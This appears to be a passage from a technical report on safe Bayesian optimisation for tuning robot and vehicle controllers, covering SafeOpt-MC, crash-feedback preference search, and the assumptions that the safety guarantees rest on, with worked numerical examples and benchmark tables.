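The search flies only settings whose lower confidence bound on g is above zero, but this does not replace the margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues, like most researchers in safe tuning, treat each measurement as g plus noise that averages to zero, so g describes only the average run. If the limit is 0.60 rad/s and a setting has g = 0, its peaks average 0.60 rad/s, and about half of its runs exceed the limit.

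This makes no difference if only the sensor is noisy, because the true peak is then the same in every run. But if the vehicle actually rotates faster in some runs, the harm is real too.

The problem doesn't show early in the search because the confidence bound is still wide, which keeps the search well away from the limit. More runs narrow the bound but don't reduce the variation between runs. After 25 runs at one setting, the uncertainty about its average peak has shrunk to 0.03/√25 = 0.006 rad/s. With bounds at two standard deviations and no margin, the search would then accept an average peak of 0.588 rad/s, and about a third of the runs at that setting would exceed 0.60 rad/s.

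Menn and colleagues replace the statistical noise model with a fixed bound on the noise, E, and subtract it from each measured g. In their simulations, E was 0.1 for both constraints. The subtraction guarantees that g is at least zero if their assumptions hold, but the next run can still be worse than g by up to E. If all of that noise were real variation in the car's motion, a setting the method accepts could reach a cross-track error of 2.1 m or a yaw rate of 0.3 rad/s. To keep every run within the original limits, the engineer would have to tighten each limit by another 0.1.

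The other solution is to constrain the probability of a violation directly, for example with g = 1% − (chance that a run exceeds 0.60 rad/s). Estimating this chance by counting violations is slow, because it takes 299 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%. Modeling how the peaks vary is much faster. If they are normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 0.03 rad/s, a 1% chance corresponds to a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, which limits the average peak to 0.53 rad/s. The probability constraint is then equivalent to the margin, but it makes the accepted risk explicit.

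### How constraints fail in practice

The most serious failure is a hazard that no constraint measures. Engineers have missed one if the machine rattles, overheats or crashes while every g is still positive. They can check for such gaps before the search by calculating g from the logs of past failures. If every g stays positive until the moment of impact in the log of a crashed flight, the list needs another constraint. Without such logs, someone who has operated the machine can watch the first trials, stop the search if something looks or sounds wrong, and then work out which signal would have shown the problem.

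A limit that is too tight keeps the search close to the starting settings, so the best score hardly changes. The score can also stall because the starting controller was already good, so the engineer needs to check where the best settings lie. If the score is still improving as the settings approach the limit, the limit is holding the search back. The starting setting may also be only just below the limit, as on the AR.Drone, so that the search needs several flights before it can expand. Relaxing the limit is justified only by evidence that harm begins at a higher level than the engineer assumed.

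Each added constraint also makes it more likely that a safe setting is rejected, because a setting has to pass all of them. Suppose that after a few flights, a safe setting has an 85% chance of passing each constraint, independently of the others. With three constraints, it passes all of them 61% of the time, and with ten, only 20%. Menn and colleagues also note that choosing suitable models takes considerably more effort when there are several functions to model. Combining similar quantities helps, as in the single limit for two axes of rotation. Constraints that protect against the same harm may be redundant, and engineers can check the log to see whether one of them always reaches its limit first.

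Sensors can make a dangerous run look safe. If a gyroscope can't read above 4 rad/s and the limit is 5 rad/s, g never falls below 1, however fast the vehicle rotates. The log then contains several identical readings in a row at the top of the range. The sensor's range should extend well past the point where harm begins. Sampling can also hide motion, since a 70 Hz vibration sampled 70 times a second produces the same reading every time.

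Data can also be wrong when the sensor is working correctly. In the Opel tests, communication protocol errors fed false measurements to the search, and the researchers recovered the correct values from the logs only afterwards. The false values affected which settings the search chose, although no violation followed. A constraint based on the worst moment is especially sensitive to such errors because one false reading can decide the result. A missing peak is worse than a falsely high one because it can lead the search to accept an unsafe setting rather than reject a safe one. A run with gaps in its data should therefore not count as evidence of safety.

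### A constraint is also a proxy

A sceptic could object that this replaces one imperfect number with several, since angular velocity doesn't measure harm directly, and neither does tracking error. A quadrotor can hit a wall while rotating slowly, or rotate quickly in the middle of an empty room without damaging anything.

The objection is correct, but the search maximizes the performance objective, whereas it only requires g to be at least zero. Maximizing the objective favors settings that score well for the wrong reasons. A setting with a margin of 0.3 rad/s has no advantage over one with 0.1, so the search doesn't favor settings that make the angular velocity seem lower than it is. Errors in the proxy matter mainly near the limit, where they can change whether a setting is allowed.

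The search often ends up near the limit. In the one-parameter search on the Opel, the best setting was close to the boundary of the safe set, and on the AR.Drone the best settings were in a corner of it. If better performance requires more aggressive control, the search will move towards whatever aggressive behaviour the constraints fail to measure. With a limit on rotation alone, for example, it could choose gains that make the quadrotor bounce up and down. Separating safety from performance reduces the search's tendency to exploit gaps in the safety measure, but doesn't eliminate it.

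Separate limits are also easier to audit than penalty weights. If the car skids at a lower yaw rate than expected, the engineer can change that one limit without touching the others. In a weighted score, the same correction would also change how the search trades every other quantity against performance. But auditing the limits can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to set a limit for.

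## Searching for better settings under the limits

Once the limits are set, the engineer has to decide whether to allow violations during the search. That depends mostly on how serious a violation would be.

| What must stay within the limits | Kind of search | What it costs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final setting | Constrained Bayesian optimisation | An unknown number of violations along the way | A cheap rig that is quick to reset |
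| All but a fixed number of experiments | Constrained Bayesian optimisation with a failure budget | Up to that many repairs | A machine with a few spare parts in stock |
| Every experiment | Safe Bayesian optimisation | A safe starting setting, slower progress and possibly a worse result | A single prototype |

In their 2026 work on crash feedback, Menn and colleagues tuned backflips on a small quadcopter. Successful trials took a median of 25 seconds, and crashed trials took 75. A crash therefore added about as much time as two more successful flights, so there was little reason to slow the search down to avoid one. There would be more reason if a crash could destroy the only vehicle, because that would end the search.

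The usual versions of all three searches fit a separate Gaussian process to the objective and to each constraint. They differ in how they use the constraint models to choose the next experiment. Unless a source is named, the numbers in the examples below were calculated for this report.

### Trading improvement against risk

A constrained search often uses a rule called expected improvement. For every untried setting, it works out how much the setting would raise the best score so far, on average, counting a worse score as no improvement:

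expected improvement = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (μ − best)/s

Here μ is the predicted score, s is its standard deviation, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The search then multiplies the result by the probability that the setting satisfies the constraint, called the probability of feasibility. For a predicted margin μ_g with standard deviation s_g, this probability is Φ(μ_g/s_g).

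Suppose the best safe score so far is 0, and the search has to choose between two settings.

| Setting | Predicted score | Predicted g | Expected improvement | Chance of being safe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 0.14 | 99% | 0.14 |
| Bold | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 0.00 ± 0.25 | 0.38 | 50% | 0.19 |

The search tries the bold setting, even though that setting has a 50% chance of breaking the limit. It would still try it at any chance of safety above 36%. The rule sets no maximum risk, so a large enough expected improvement can outweigh a high chance of damage. A safe search would reject the bold setting because its lower confidence bound on g, at two standard deviations, is −0.5.

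In return, the constrained search can test settings anywhere in the range instead of working outwards from a safe start. Stenger and colleagues list hardware uses on a CNC machine and a four-legged robot, and point out two weaknesses in the rule. It needs at least one feasible result, since otherwise there is no "best so far" to improve on. It also needs changes when scores are noisy, because the best score so far may just be lucky. They recommend a constrained form of max-value entropy search, which chooses the experiment that should reveal the most about the best achievable score.

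A failure budget limits how many times the search may violate the constraints. Stenger and colleagues describe it as a middle course between constrained and safe search. A crude way to apply the budget is to require a minimum probability of safety for every trial. With 30 trials at exactly 90%, the search would have three failures on average and a 35% chance of more than three. At 95%, the chance of more than three falls to 6%. These figures hold only if the model's probabilities are correct. If the model underestimates the risk, the search will use up the budget early. The engineer also needs a rule for what happens when the budget runs out, such as stopping or switching to a safe search.

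### When a run only crashes or succeeds

Some experiments record only whether the robot fell, not how close it came to falling, so there is no safety margin to model. A run that ends in a fall may also have no usable performance score. The search then has to locate the dangerous settings from falls alone.

A fixed penalty for crashes distorts the model of the score, as the earlier example with a penalty of −10 showed. Stenger and colleagues describe two alternatives. The first fills in the missing score with a pessimistic prediction from the model. If a nearby flight has scored −0.5 and the crash is one length scale away, the lower confidence bound there is about −2. Entering −2 instead of −10 steers the search away from the crash without creating a sharp drop that the model can't fit. The method also needs no change to the rule that selects experiments.

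The second alternative is to train a classifier that predicts the probability of a crash at each setting. This keeps crashes out of the score model but adds another model with its own fixed values to choose.

Menn and colleagues' method, CrashPBO, does without numerical scores altogether and uses only a person's preferences and crash reports. The algorithm assumes that each setting has a hidden quality f, which the person perceives with some noise σ:

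chance of preferring A to B = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ) )

If A is better than B by σ, the person picks A 76% of the time. The algorithm uses many such choices to fit a Gaussian process to the hidden quality.

The algorithm adds an artificial comparison for each pair of a crashed and a successful setting, ranking the crashed one lower. Twelve successes and three crashes produce 36 such comparisons. They lower the predicted quality of settings near the crashes, without anyone having to assign a crash a score. At least one experiment in the first pair has to succeed.

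Menn and colleagues tested the method on four standard mathematical functions and on random functions with one to eight settings. They set a threshold that made about half of each range count as a crash, and started each search from 20 different points. How much the method helped depended on what the person compared.

| Each new trial is compared with | Crash rate without crash reports | Crash rate with crash reports |
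|---|---|---|
| The best trial so far | 30% | 11% |
| The previous trial | 34% | 17% |
| Another new trial | 18% | 12% |

The 63% reduction in crashes comes from the first row. With two new trials each time, crashes fell by only a third, because that search crashed less often to begin with. The quality of the final settings hardly changed.

On a real rotating pendulum, the method failed to swing the pendulum up in 4 of 20 trials. The same search without crash reports failed in 8, and random settings failed in 9. With a 5 g weight added, the three failed in 6, 8 and 12 trials. The ranking was the same in both cases, but each count comes from a single search, and chance could easily explain differences of this size.

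A person can also use crash reports to limit wear. In the pendulum search without the weight, the person reported eight crashes, but four of these were successful swing-ups that they judged too aggressive. Large swings hit a guard and wear the machine, so reporting them as crashes let the person limit wear without choosing a signal or writing a formula. This works only for harm that a person can see, so an overheating motor would need a sensor.

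### SafeOpt-MC step by step

If every experiment must be safe, the search needs a measured margin for each constraint and a rule for deciding when a setting has been shown to be safe enough. SafeOpt-MC, the method that Berkenkamp and colleagues used on the AR.Drone, repeats the following steps.

1. **Fit the models.** The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the objective f and to each constraint g_i, and calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every setting on a grid.
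2. **Find the safe set.** A setting belongs to it if its lower bound is at least zero for every constraint, or if the engineer supplied it as safe at the start.
3. **Find the settings that may be best.** These are the safe settings whose upper bound on f is at least as high as the highest lower bound on f in the safe set. Any other safe setting almost certainly scores worse than one already known.
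4. **Find the settings that may enlarge the safe set.** For each safe setting, the algorithm imagines an experiment that returns the upper bound on g. If this would bring at least one new setting into the safe set, the setting is a candidate.
5. **Choose the most uncertain candidate.** From both groups together, the algorithm picks the setting with the widest gap between u and l, on any of the functions.
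6. **Run the experiment and repeat.**

An example with four settings shows how the steps fit together. Suppose there is one constraint, and the models give these bounds.

| Setting | Bounds on f | Bounds on g |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| B | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| C | −0.3 to 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.60 |
| D | 0.3 to 1.5 | −0.10 to 0.60 |

D looks the most promising, but its lower bound on g is negative, so the search can't try it yet. Among the safe settings, A scores at least 0.2, which B might beat but C can't. However, C lies next to D. If a measured margin of 0.60 at C would be enough to bring D into the safe set, then all three safe settings are candidates for the next experiment. The widest gaps between their upper and lower bounds are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.58 for C, so the search tries C next.

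A search for good scores alone would have chosen B. SafeOpt-MC also tests poor settings when the results might show that better ones are safe. Early in a search, it tests almost only these, because the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe set. Later, it alternates between settings at the edge and settings that may be best.

Step 5 compares uncertainties in different units, which can distort the choice. If the score in the example were in metres, converting it to centimetres would make its gaps a hundred times larger, and the constraint would no longer affect the choice of what to learn. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each gap by the prior standard deviation of its function.

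The algorithm has no built-in stopping point, so most engineers fix the number of experiments in advance or stop when the performance is good enough. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) stops the search when two consecutive trials have similar settings and similar scores. This can end the search too soon, because the algorithm may just be repeating a measurement near the edge of the safe set.

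When the search ends, it returns the safe setting with the highest lower bound on f. If the search in the example stopped now, it would return A because A's score is more certain, even though B might be better.

### Why the engineer has to supply a safe start

Before the first experiment, the model has no data showing that any setting is safe. For the AR.Drone flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues gave the constraint on angular velocity a prior mean of zero, a prior standard deviation κ of 0.25 and a noise standard deviation σ of 0.1. With bounds at two standard deviations, as in their first search, the lower bound starts at −0.5 for every setting, so the safe set is empty.

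Suppose the quadrotor flies the starting setting n times, with an average measured margin of 0.1. The model then predicts

g = n κ² × 0.1 / (n κ² + σ²)

variance = κ² σ² / (n κ² + σ²)

For one flight, the prediction is 0.0625 × 0.1/0.0725 = 0.086. The standard deviation is √(0.000625/0.0725) = 0.093, so the lower bound is 0.086 − 2 × 0.093 ≈ −0.10. Because this is below zero, the setting doesn't qualify as safe under the model, even though the quadrotor has just flown it within the limit. The table continues the calculation, and its last column shows how far the time constant can move from its starting value before the lower bound falls below zero, using the published length scale of 0.2.

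| Flights at the starting setting | Predicted g | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Safe change in time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.500 | None |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.093 | −0.099 | None |
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.068 | −0.043 | None |
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.049 | −0.002 | None |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0.010 s |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.018 s |
| 25 | 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.059 | 0.022 s |

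The search would have ruled out all five flights needed to certify the starting setting, so the engineer has to supply an initial safe set of settings. The algorithm treats these settings as safe whatever the model predicts, and uses them to collect its first data.

The last column also shows why a search can seem stuck. Even with unlimited flights at the starting setting, the time constant could move by only 0.024 s, so on a grid with a spacing of 0.05 s the safe set would never grow. If the measured margin were 0.3 instead of 0.1, a single flight would give a lower bound of 0.07 and allow a change of 0.045 s. A gentler starting setting saves experiments because a larger margin is easier to distinguish from the noise and allows longer steps. The search can also move further with results from several settings than with results from one, because the model can then estimate the trend between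 them.

The initial safe set can contain several settings, each a combination of gains. Zagorowska and colleagues tuned three gains of a simulated ball-screw drive, a motor that moves a carriage along a threaded shaft, and supplied four starting points from simulation. One starting point was safe with a position gain of 10, but raising that gain to 30 while keeping the other two unchanged made the drive unstable. Two other starting points were safe with position gains of 42 and 90 because their speed gains were different. Evidence that a value of one gain was safe therefore doesn't carry over once the other gains have changed.

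The starting points also differed in safety, with a constraint value of about 5 at three of them and 0.005 at the fourth. Starting that close to the limit is a poor choice on a real machine, where a small difference from the simulation could mean the point violates the constraint.

### What the theorem promises

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that SafeOpt-MC is both safe and, eventually, close to the best that a safe search can achieve. The engineer chooses a failure probability δ, such as 1%, and an accuracy ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of these statements then hold:

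safety: g_i(a_n) ≥ 0 for every experiment n and every constraint i

optimality: f(â_n) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every n ≥ n*

Here a_n is the setting in experiment n, â_n is the setting the search would return at that point, f*_ε is the best score over all settings the search can safely reach, and n* is a finite number of experiments.

The first statement covers the whole search at once. It doesn't allow a 1% chance of an unsafe setting in each experiment, which would add up, but a 1% chance that any experiment uses one. For this, the confidence bounds have to be wide enough to contain the true functions at every setting and in every experiment. The theorem sets their width at β standard deviations, with

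β = B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

B limits how complicated the functions can be, and γ measures how much the experiments so far could have revealed about them. If the bounds contain the true functions, every setting the search tries is safe, because it tries only settings with l ≥ 0, and the true g is at least l.

The second statement is less useful for planning. n* grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε². For 10,000 reachable settings, a noise of 0.1, an accuracy of 0.1 and functions with a prior standard deviation of 1, the formula gives more than 1.7 million experiments. But the first AR.Drone search, which also had 10,000 settings to choose from, found good gains in 30 flights. The theorem describes the worst case, and real searches need far fewer experiments because nearby settings behave alike.

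The proof also uses a slightly different algorithm from the one in the flights. In the version with the full proof, the engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant L, the most a constraint can change per unit change in the settings. The algorithm uses L to decide how far from a safe setting it may go. Berkenkamp and colleagues left L out of the flights because it is hard to choose, since the search becomes too cautious if L is too high and dangerous if it is too low. They prove that the version without L keeps the safety guarantee, but not that it explores everything it could reach. Both results depend on assumptions about the functions and the noise, which an engineer has to check separately.

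### Settings the search can never reach

The theorem compares the search with f*_ε rather than with the best safe score overall. The difference comes from settings that are safe but that no safe search could discover. A setting a is within reach if, for every constraint, the safe set contains a setting a′ with

g_i(a′) − ε − L × distance(a, a′) ≥ 0

The reachable region is what remains after adding such settings again and again until there are no more to add.

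In an example with one controller setting a, the true margin is g(a) = 0.35 − 0.5a, L = 1, ε = 0.05, and the search starts at a = 0. The margin there is 0.35, so the search can certify settings up to 0.30. At 0.30 the margin is 0.20, so it can certify settings up to 0.45. Each step is half as long as the one before, so the next two end at 0.525 and 0.5625, and the search never gets past 0.6, although settings up to 0.7 are safe. A smaller ε would let the search get closer to 0.7 but require more experiments.

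A gap in the safe settings limits the search more. Suppose the margin becomes positive again beyond 0.9, and the best score is at 1.2. The search can't get there without crossing the unsafe settings between 0.7 and 0.9, however many experiments it runs. Rotating machines can have gaps like this. A spindle may vibrate dangerously near a resonant speed and run smoothly above it, so a search that raises the speed in small safe steps stops below that speed.

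Tuning can get past a gap in the safe settings in three ways. If the controller has two or more settings, the search may find a safe route around the gap by changing another setting first. The engineer can also supply a second starting point on the far side, for example from simulation. Or the engineer can accept some violations and use a constrained search, which isn't confined to the region around its start.

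Menn and colleagues' benchmark shows how strict safety can limit performance. SafeOpt rarely crashed on the random functions, where its model had the correct fixed values, but it explored so little of the range that its final settings were no better than those from a random search. On the standard test functions, where someone had to guess the fixed values, it sometimes never left its starting region, and it crashed slightly more often than the crash-feedback method. About half of every range was unsafe in these tests, which puts a cautious method at a disadvantage. On a machine such as the quadrotor, with a wide safe region around a reasonable starting controller, the performance loss is probably smaller.

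### Changing the task during the search

A setting that is safe for one task may not be safe for another, as happened when the AR.Drone flew circles at different speeds. Running a separate search for each speed would waste data, since a controller that flies smoothly at 1.0 m/s will probably do so at 1.1 m/s. SafeOpt-MC can instead treat speed as a context, a quantity that affects the results but that the search doesn't choose. Battery level, payload and weather can also be contexts if they are measurable.

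The model multiplies two correlations:

correlation = (similarity of the settings) × (similarity of the contexts)

For speed, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a length scale of 0.25 m/s. With their usual kernel, results at 1.0 m/s have a correlation of 0.85 with results for the same setting at 1.1 m/s, 0.48 at 1.25 m/s and 0.03 at 1.8 m/s. Flights at the lowest speed therefore give almost no information about flights at the highest, so the search has to increase the speed gradually.

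Suppose many flights at 1.0 m/s have shown that a setting has a margin of 0.4 rad/s. With the published prior standard deviation, the model would certify the same setting up to about 1.13 m/s. New flights at that speed would allow another step. If the margin stayed at 0.4 rad/s, reaching 1.8 m/s would take seven such steps. But margins change with speed, and every step also has to satisfy the cap on tracking error.

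The safety guarantee still holds when the context changes, provided the model can already identify at least one safe setting for the new context. Berkenkamp and colleagues met this condition by choosing the speed themselves. An engineer can't control the wind, so the system needs a fallback for unfamiliar conditions, such as landing and asking for help.

### Tuning many settings at once

Each AR.Drone search tuned two settings. A grid with 25 values per setting has 625 points for two settings, 244 million for six and 95 trillion for ten. SafeOpt-MC checks every point on the grid, and step 4 is the slowest because it repeats part of the calculation for each possible new measurement.

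Zagorowska and colleagues replaced the grid with an optimisation routine called pattern search. It tests a few points around the current one, moves to a better one if it finds one, and otherwise tests points closer to the current one. They compared the two approaches on the simulated ball-screw drive, using a laptop.

| Method | Computing time | Cost of the final controller |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 1,000 points | 14 s | 7.0 |
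| Grid of 2,500 points | 56 s | 4.3 |
| Pattern search, strict tolerances | 268 s | 3.4 |
| Pattern search, loose tolerances | 17 s | 3.4 |

With loose tolerances, pattern search was faster than the finer grid and found a better controller, but the result depended on how far apart its first points were. With wider initial spacing and the same tolerances, it finished in 6 s with an objective value of 5.8.

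Zagorowska and colleagues leave the routine's effect on the safety guarantee to future work. A routine that stops early may miss the most informative setting, which slows the search. Stopping early need not make the search unsafe, as long as the algorithm checks the lower bounds of the chosen setting before the machine runs it.

The number of experiments also grows with the number of settings, and faster computing doesn't reduce it. LineBO searches along one line at a time through the range of settings, so each search has only one dimension. According to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, LineBO's published results took 400 to 1,000 iterations. At five minutes per experiment, that is 33 to 83 hours of machine time.

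The paper's own method, SafeCtrlBO, gains more information from each experiment by changing the kernel. The usual kernel multiplies the similarities of the individual gains, so it treats two settings as unrelated if they differ strongly in just one. If two settings agree in five gains and differ by three length scales in the sixth, a standard Gaussian kernel gives them a correlation of 0.01, while an additive kernel that averages the six similarities gives 0.84.

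The average is accurate only if each gain has its own separate effect, which is rarely true of controllers that feed into one another. SafeCtrlBO therefore adds terms for every pair of gains, every group of three and so on. With equal weights, the correlation in the example becomes 0.50. Each measurement then informs predictions for more distant settings than it would with the standard kernel, and the model can still represent interactions. But if the weights understate the interactions, the bounds will be too narrow, and the search will try settings that the data don't justify.

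SafeCtrlBO also simplifies step 4 by considering only settings at the edge of the safe set. In a search over six gains, this reduced the computing time per iteration from about 48 to 28 seconds. The method first uses a fixed number of trials to enlarge the safe set, then searches inside it for the best score.

The paper tested it on mathematical functions of two, six and ten settings, with 100 searches on each. None of the safe methods broke a limit. An unconstrained method found the best scores but broke the limit in 7% of its trials with two settings, 19% with six and 63% with ten. The three functions differ in more than their number of settings, so the increase can't be taken as a general rule, but it does show that only a small part of a large range may be safe.

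The paper then tuned six controller gains for an electric motor, running five searches of 100 trials with each method. The score rewarded a fast response with little overshoot and little steady-state error (the error that remains once the speed has settled). Limits applied to the score, the steady-state error and the control signal.

| Method | Best score (11.7 at the start) | Threshold violations in five searches |
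|---|---|---|
| SafeCtrlBO | 28.8 | 39 |
| SafeOpt, adapted to many settings | 21.4 | 39 |
| A two-stage variant of SafeOpt | 23.7 | 61 |
| Three versions of LineBO | 12.2 to 14.7 | 1, 4 and 5 |

LineBO's low counts are not comparable with those of the other methods, because LineBO could handle only a threshold on the score and had no limits on steady-state error or the control signal. Each best score is the highest from five searches, so it is better evidence of what a method can find than of what it usually finds.

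Most of SafeCtrlBO's 39 violations were of the threshold on the score, which the paper calls a soft limit because a slow response or a large overshoot doesn't damage the motor. A smaller number were of the limit on steady-state error. The paper first introduces that limit as a way to keep the motor stable but later says that breaking it isn't unsafe. According to the paper, the search never broke the limit on the control signal, which protects the motor from excessive current.

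## Checking what the safety guarantee depends on

A reviewer of a safe search has to check whether the constraints describe the hazards and whether the search keeps to the constraints. The first depends on the choice of signals and limits. The second depends on whether the confidence bounds contain the true constraint functions, which the theorem about SafeOpt-MC guarantees only under assumptions that someone has to check for each machine. The numbers in the examples below are original calculations unless a source is named.

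### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a number B that limits how complicated the unknown functions can be. A kernel defines a family of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), built from weighted sums of copies of the kernel centered at different settings. Each function in the family has an RKHS norm, which is larger for tall or jagged curves than for low, gentle ones. B must be at least as large as the norm of each unknown function.

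A lower bound on the norm is easy to calculate, because no function in the family can exceed its norm times the prior standard deviation κ in absolute value. For angular velocity on the AR.Drone, κ was 0.25 rad/s. If some setting in the search range would make the vehicle rotate at 1.5 rad/s, then g at that setting is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, and B has to be at least 4. The true norm is larger if g changes sharply between neighbouring settings, and nobody can determine that from a few flights.

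There are four more assumptions:

- The kernel fits the machine. The true g has to belong to the family that the engineer's kernel defines, including its length scale.
- The noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that it averages to zero and that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution.
- The starting settings really are safe.
- The machine stays the same throughout the search. In the version with the full proof, the safe set never shrinks, so a setting that qualified on a fresh battery still counts as safe on a weak one.

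Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the confidence bounds don't rely on the unknown function g being random. They hold even for the worst g in the family, as long as its norm is at most B. This makes the safety guarantee strong, but it no longer applies if B is smaller than the norm of the actual function.

### The confidence multiplier

B is the first term of the multiplier that sets the width of the confidence bounds:

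β = B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

The paper writes the multiplier as β^(1/2). As before, σ is the size of the noise, δ is the accepted probability of failure over the whole search, and γ, which grows with every experiment, is the most information the experiments so far could have revealed.

With σ = 0.1 rad/s and δ = 1%, the second term is 0.95 before the first flight. But because σ has units and B is dimensionless, an engineer can get almost any answer from the printed formula by changing the units. In degrees per second, the same noise is 5.7 and the second term becomes 54, although nothing about the quadrotor has changed.

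Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a version without this problem, because it divides the noise by the noise level that the Gaussian process assumes. If the two are equal and below 1, it becomes

β = B + √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

where I is the identity matrix and K is the matrix of kernel values between all the settings tried so far. For the angular-velocity model with δ = 1%, the square root is 3.0 before the first flight. After 30 flights it is 3.8 if they all used one setting, and 8.3 if they used settings too far apart to be correlated. With B = 4, the multiplier is therefore at least 7.

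On the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiplier of 2. If the measured margin is 0.1 rad/s, certifying the starting setting takes five flights with that multiplier, but 63 with the formula above and B = 4. It is of little use to fly 63 times to confirm what the engineer already knew, which explains why people replace the formula with a constant. But Fiedler and colleagues mention earlier numerical experiments in which the calculated bounds were often not much larger than the usual constants.

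Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a constant roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole search. At two standard deviations, a correct model leaves a 2.3% chance that the true g lies below its lower bound. Suppose a search tries 30 settings whose lower bounds are all exactly zero and whose errors are independent. The chance that at least one setting is unsafe is 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about 50%.

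This example is deliberately pessimistic. Many settings in a real search have lower bounds well above zero, and repeating a setting adds no new chance of being wrong about it. Errors at neighbouring settings also tend to be correlated, so 30 settings don't carry 30 independent risks. But SafeOpt-MC often picks settings at the edge of the safe set, where the lower bound is close to zero, and the 2.3% figure is correct only if the kernel is correct.

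### Testing the constant

Other groups have used 3 or 4 instead of 2. Fiedler and colleagues argue that any such constant invalidates the theoretical guarantee, and they tested whether using one leads to actual violations.

They first checked the bounds without running a search. They generated 100 random functions of one setting, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points each from every function. They then fitted a Gaussian process to each data set, using the correct kernel and noise level, and checked whether the true function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. On average, it left those bounds in 27% of the data sets. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the bounds must have held almost always for some functions and failed most of the time for others.

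They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions, with different ways of setting the multiplier. The last column shows the search's progress from the safety threshold (0%) to the best possible score (100%).

| Multiplier | Searches that never started | Searches with a violation, average | Searches with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
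| Calculated, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Calculated, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Calculated, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With the constant, about one search in 25 broke the limit. For the worst function, more than one in four did. The worst case is the relevant one because a guarantee has to hold for every function the assumptions allow, and an engineer can't tell in advance which kind of function the machine has. The correct norm bound prevented every violation but kept almost a third of the searches from starting. Doubling the bound kept two thirds from starting.

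These functions are artificial, and Fiedler and colleagues set the threshold so that a substantial part of each range was unsafe. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a quadrotor would crash. But SafeOpt also had an advantage in these tests, because it used a correct limit on the function's slope as well as the confidence bounds. The version on the AR.Drone relied on the confidence bounds alone.

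### The norm bound cannot be looked up

Fiedler and colleagues looked for a way for engineers to obtain the right B, which the table suggests using to calculate the multiplier. They concluded that, as far as they know, none exists for realistic problems. Mathematicians can express the norm in several ways, for example as a kind of energy that gives more weight to rapid variation, but none of these converts what an engineer knows about a machine, such as its mass or its delays, into a number.

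Estimating B from data doesn't solve the problem either. The general formulas give only lower bounds on the norm, like the "at least 4" calculated above. More experiments can raise the estimate, but they can't rule out a higher true norm. The formulas also need exact function values, while experiments give noisy ones. Like the constant 2, these estimates can serve as heuristics.

Choosing a large B does not solve the problem, as the row with B = 20 shows, and without a way to calculate the norm, nobody can tell how large B must be. The engineer also cannot adjust the multiplier by trial and error, because finding out that it is too small means violating the safety constraint.

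In their 2025 summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues conclude that it is currently impossible to ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type methods in practice if that safety relies on a norm bound. They don't dispute that the methods have worked on many machines. The 2024 paper describes these methods as producing cautious behaviour rather than enforcing a hard limit. That seems a fair description of the AR.Drone flights, and cautious behaviour is very useful on a machine that can survive an occasional mistake.

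### Errors in the length scale

If the length scale is four times too long, every search step that the model allows from the same data is also four times too long. On the AR.Drone, after a single flight with a measured margin of 0.3 rad/s, the model would then allow the time constant to change by 0.18 s instead of 0.045 s.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this error with a calculated multiplier and the correct norm. With a length scale four times too long, they report violations in 12.57% of all searches, but only 943 violations in 10,000 searches (9.43%) for the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above the 1% that the guarantee was supposed to allow. A length scale five times too short made the search slower. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference.

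Fitting the length scale to the data during the search can lead to steps that are too long. The early experiments all lie close to the start and give similar results, so the fitted length scale can easily be too large, as if g changed slowly everywhere. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided this by fixing the length scales and variances before the first flight, since the true function may lie outside a model's bounds when the model is fitted to data it helped to select. Menn and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which fitting these values during a SafeOpt-MC search led to violations.

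### Limiting the slope instead

The alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose is Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, or LoSBO. It keeps the Gaussian process for choosing informative experiments but no longer uses it to decide what is safe. For safety it needs only the Lipschitz constant L, which limits the slope of g, and a bound E on the noise in any single measurement. After an experiment at setting a with measured margin y, a new setting a′ counts as safe if

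y − E − L × distance(a, a′) ≥ 0

The proof has two steps. The true margin at a is at least y − E, because the noise can't exceed E. Moving to a′ reduces that margin by at most L times the distance. What remains is at least zero, so a′ is certain to be safe, provided L and E are correct. The multiplier now affects only the choice of experiments, so an engineer can change it or refit the length scale mid-search without affecting safety.

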